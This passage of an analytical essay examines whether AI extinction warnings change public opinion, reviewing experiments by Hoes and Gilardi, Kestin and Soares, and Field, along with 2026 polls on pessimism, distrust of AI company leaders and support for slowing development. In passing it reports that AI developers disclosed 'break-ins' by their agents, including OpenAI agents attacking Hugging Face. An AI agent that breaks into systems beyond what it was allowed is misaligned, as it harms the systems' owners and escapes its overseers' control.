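| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
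| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. If all of them were false, about three p-values would still fall below 0.05 by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45), so they adjusted their p-values upward.

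The effects on belief were small. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is the same average change as 28 in 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not moving. Six of the seven results for immediate harms were also rises, but only one was clearly more than chance.

The exception was in Study 2, which had 1,500 American and 1,500 British participants. Those who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would have less impact, as the distraction claim predicts. The result narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and Study 3, with 4,800 Americans, did not reproduce it. The figures for Study 3 imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a large fall is unlikely but a very small one is possible. The methods also differed, as participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen harm of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them.

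Hoes does not seem to have wanted to defend the warnings. She called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results, according to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the paper. The experiments' main limits are in their design. People answered straight after reading, so the experiments did not test whether the effect lasts a week. Prolific's users were also less worried about AI than other Americans in the Sentience Institute's 2024 comparison, and everyone took part two years before developers disclosed their agents' break-ins.

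### Readers and institutions

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a well-known version of the distraction claim, a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The experiments are evidence against the claim that such talk distracts individual readers. Someone using a rating scale can give both extinction and biased hiring software a ten, without having to choose between them. In practice, worries about AI seem to occur together more often than they compete.

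Institutions have limited time, space and money. If a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings on AI each year and gives four of them to catastrophe, only six are left for discrimination, fake videos and everything else, even if every member is as concerned about those subjects as before. Space on a newspaper's front page and money for a foundation's grants are limited in the same way. An experiment that collects people's ratings cannot detect this kind of distraction.

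But warnings might also increase the total amount of attention. If alarm about extinction led the committee to hold sixteen hearings instead of ten, six could cover catastrophe without reducing the number on other subjects. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk was discussed in the White House and Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. That shows the subject reached politicians, but not what they would otherwise have discussed. To find out, researchers would need to compare several years of records of hearings, grants or news articles.

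Hoes's own conclusion was fairly modest. She said in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", which leaves open the possibility that it sometimes could.

### An audience at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared attendees' views before and after an hour-long event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

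About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
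|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, which makes sense because they were hearing many of the arguments for the first time. The pattern among experts is based on two people who lowered their estimates. Participants reported their familiarity with the topic only after the event, so those who found the talk eye-opening might have been more likely to say they had known little beforehand.

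The size of the average change depends partly on how the survey grouped the answers. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range in their calculations. A rise from 59% to 61% would therefore count as 20 points, while a rise from 41% to 59% would count as no change.

The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice or of sitting in a sympathetic audience. The researchers were also the speaker and moderator, and some people may have given the answer they thought was expected, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

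The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterward 96% did. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters shown the same sentence agreed. People who choose to attend a talk about AI causing human extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who don't, so the result is weak evidence of how a sceptical audience would react.

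### Four texts for AI experts

People who build AI might be harder to persuade. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by giving AI experts one of four texts at random. ("P(doom)" is a nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) One text was by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote a leading AI textbook. Another was Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and a third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, did not mention existential risk and served as the baseline.

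The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their average concern rose very slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The four texts produced similar results.

This does not show that arguments have no effect on experts, because the study was too small to detect a modest one. Field emailed 1,090 people, 111 took part and 87 got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Ratings of the "overstated" statement had a standard deviation of 1.19 points. If two groups of 22 are compared after reading, the difference has a 95% margin of about

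1.96 × 1.19 × √(2 / 22) = 0.70 points

Hoes and Gilardi's clearest effects were between 0.18 and 0.28 points on a scale of the same length. Field also had each expert's earlier answers, which narrows the margin of error somewhat, but Field could still easily have missed an effect of that size.

Field suggests that experts may dismiss the danger because they don't know the arguments. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

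### The messenger and the remedy

Unlike the warnings in these studies, AI companies' warnings come from the people who make the product. An experiment could measure the effect of the source by giving everyone the same warning and attributing it at random to a company, a scientist or a government. The experts in Field's study liked Russell's text best, but it differed from the others in its arguments as well as its author, so his reputation may not have influenced their preference.

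Older research on persuasion suggests that distrusted speakers can still be convincing when they seem to argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster and colleagues had people read arguments about the powers of the courts. A convicted criminal persuaded few readers that courts should have less power, but he was very effective when he argued that they should have more. An AI executive who says AI is dangerous could be more persuasive for the same reason, but only to listeners who think the warning goes against the company's interests, not to those who consider it a sales pitch.

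The effect of a warning may also depend on whether it tells people what they can do. In 1992, Kim Witte proposed that people who feel threatened but helpless try to control their fear instead of the danger, for example by avoiding the subject. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 248 samples and found that frightening messages were moderately persuasive on average, and more so when they included advice on how to act. They found no circumstances in which such messages backfired. Much of this research is about health, though, where a frightened person can get vaccinated or stop smoking. People can't make an AI company's agents safer by changing their own habits, so a remedy would usually be political, such as supporting a law.

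Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise people because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot easily relate extinction to their own lives. The researchers prefer messages about jobs, relationships and mental health. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, which partly supports that advice. But headlines about extinction did change the participants' beliefs, so such messages have some use, at least in the short term.

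### Before and after the summer of 2026

The summer of 2026 brought the break-ins, a letter from more than a thousand AI employees and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Yet general opinion of AI hardly moved in one series of polls. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March, and 53% did in September. The two polls had margins of error of 3.3 and 3.5 points, so the margin on the change is

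√(3.3² + 3.5²) = 4.8 points

The real change could be anything from a fall of nearly seven points to a rise of nearly three, so a large increase in pessimism about daily life is unlikely.

That doesn't rule out an increase in fear of revolt, because someone can find a chatbot useful every day and still become more afraid that AI agents will escape control. Opposite changes can also offset each other. If the break-ins made 5% of people more pessimistic while 7% became more optimistic because AI had helped them at work, the total would fall by two points. Even a clear rise would not have proved that the break-ins or the warnings caused it, since almost everyone saw the same news about AI, jobs and data centres at the same time.

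Quinnipiac's other questions do not provide the missing comparison. In March, 80% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and in September 73% were concerned that it could threaten human survival. Because the two questions differ, the lower September figure is not evidence that concern fell.

By contrast, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll taken on 18–21 September, found a wide party gap. 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's repeated question about AI ending humanity is closer to fear of revolt, and liberals' concern about it had risen by 19 points since 2023. But YouGov had already reported a rise among Americans in general during 2025, so the events of the following summer cannot explain all of the increase.

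Surveys that return to the same people measure change more precisely. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,241 adults who answered in February and March and again in June and July. Between the two surveys, Anthropic held back its Mythos model as too dangerous for general release.

| Opinion | Feb–March | June–July | Change | 95% range of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
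| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 | −7.2 to +2.4 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 | −2.1 to +7.2 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 | +6.9 to +16.6 |

The table compares the full samples, about 1,300 people each time. Results were similar among the 1,241 who answered twice. The jump in opposition to data centres shows that the survey could detect a real change of opinion, so the warnings about Mythos probably did not make the public much more pessimistic about AI in general. The survey is less useful for judging the effect of the break-ins, because it ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

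The longer trend is also a reason not to attribute too much to one summer. Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" figure had already risen from 44% to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which used a similar question but also let people answer that harm and good were equal, found that 40% expected more harm in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The extinction statement of 2023 evidently did not start a steady rise in pessimism.

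### Distrust of company leaders

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Just 3% had a lot. Gallup asked about all businesses that use AI, not just the companies that develop it. The share who trusted these businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30.

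Whether distrust weakens a company's warning depends on why people distrust the company. One person may think executives exaggerate the danger to raise money, while another thinks they are hiding how bad it is. Both would tell a pollster they had no trust at all, but the first would discount a warning and the second would take it as an understatement.

In the September poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival and 74% distrusted the companies' leaders, so at least 47% must have been in both groups. Distrust evidently doesn't lead most people to dismiss the danger, although they may have learned about it from scientists, films or the news instead of from a company.

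A company that warns about its own AI usually claims both that AI is dangerous and that the company is handling the danger responsibly. Someone who accepts the first claim but not the second has a good reason to want outside control. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. At least 60% of adults therefore both distrusted the leaders and wanted independent standards. Distrust is not the only reason for wanting them, since at least 12% of adults, nearly half of those who did not say they distrusted the leaders, supported them too.

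Much of this demand existed before the summer. In March, 74% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. The 86% support for safety standards is not evidence of a further rise, because the Quinnipiac question was about the government's record. Safety standards are also easy to support, since few people oppose safety and the question did not say who would write the standards or what they would cost.

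People are less sure who should be in charge. In Annenberg's first survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead in regulating AI, 15% preferred the states, and 33% were unsure. In October, the Los Angeles Times reported that 67% of Americans disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and that few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Many people seem to want someone to control the companies but have little confidence in the politicians who would have to arrange it.

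### Slowing down or stopping

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but support for stopping depends on the alternatives.

| Poll, 2026 | Answers |
|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October | Development is too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Politico and Public First, September | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Slow down 47%, stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, other answers 23% |

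Politico's poll, reported by The Blaze, asked respondents to choose between pausing and continuing AI development. It had no option for people who wanted companies to go more carefully without halting, which may explain why so many said they did not know. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate option, and more people chose it than stopping. In total, 77% chose one of the two. CBS News also found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

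The 30% who chose stopping wanted companies to stop only until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. It isn't clear how many would support an indefinite ban, or how they would decide that an evaluation was good enough.

### Fatalism and anger

Some people who believe a warning may decide that nothing can be done. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of voters thought extinction by AI was likely, and that 25% thought so but did not name AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% of voters who expected extinction and named AI, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, 5% to 6% named AI. Expecting extinction seems to make almost no difference to whether people treat AI as a leading political issue, although the figures are rounded and the groups who named AI are small.

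Some of these voters may not care, and others may feel helpless, as the truck driver Ron Theusch seemed to. Still others may expect extinction in the distant future, or may have called it likely without much thought. Voters also had only two choices, and someone who cannot afford rent may put the cost of living first whatever they believe about AI. Pollsters would have to ask whether people think anything can reduce the danger to tell whether they are fatalistic.

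The AP-NORC poll story also quotes Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, who was angry instead of resigned. She objected that the government was letting companies "do whatever they want" and rejected the argument that America must hurry because China is doing so. She seemed to think the outcome could be changed, and blamed particular people for not changing it.

Opposition to data centres is the clearest sign of growing hostility in the polls. In Annenberg's surveys, it rose by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats in about four months, while expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed. A sudden fear of revolt is therefore an unlikely cause, and local disputes over electricity and water are a more likely one. The petrol bomb thrown at Sam Altman's home was much more serious, but a single attack cannot show how a warning affects the millions of people who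 hear it.
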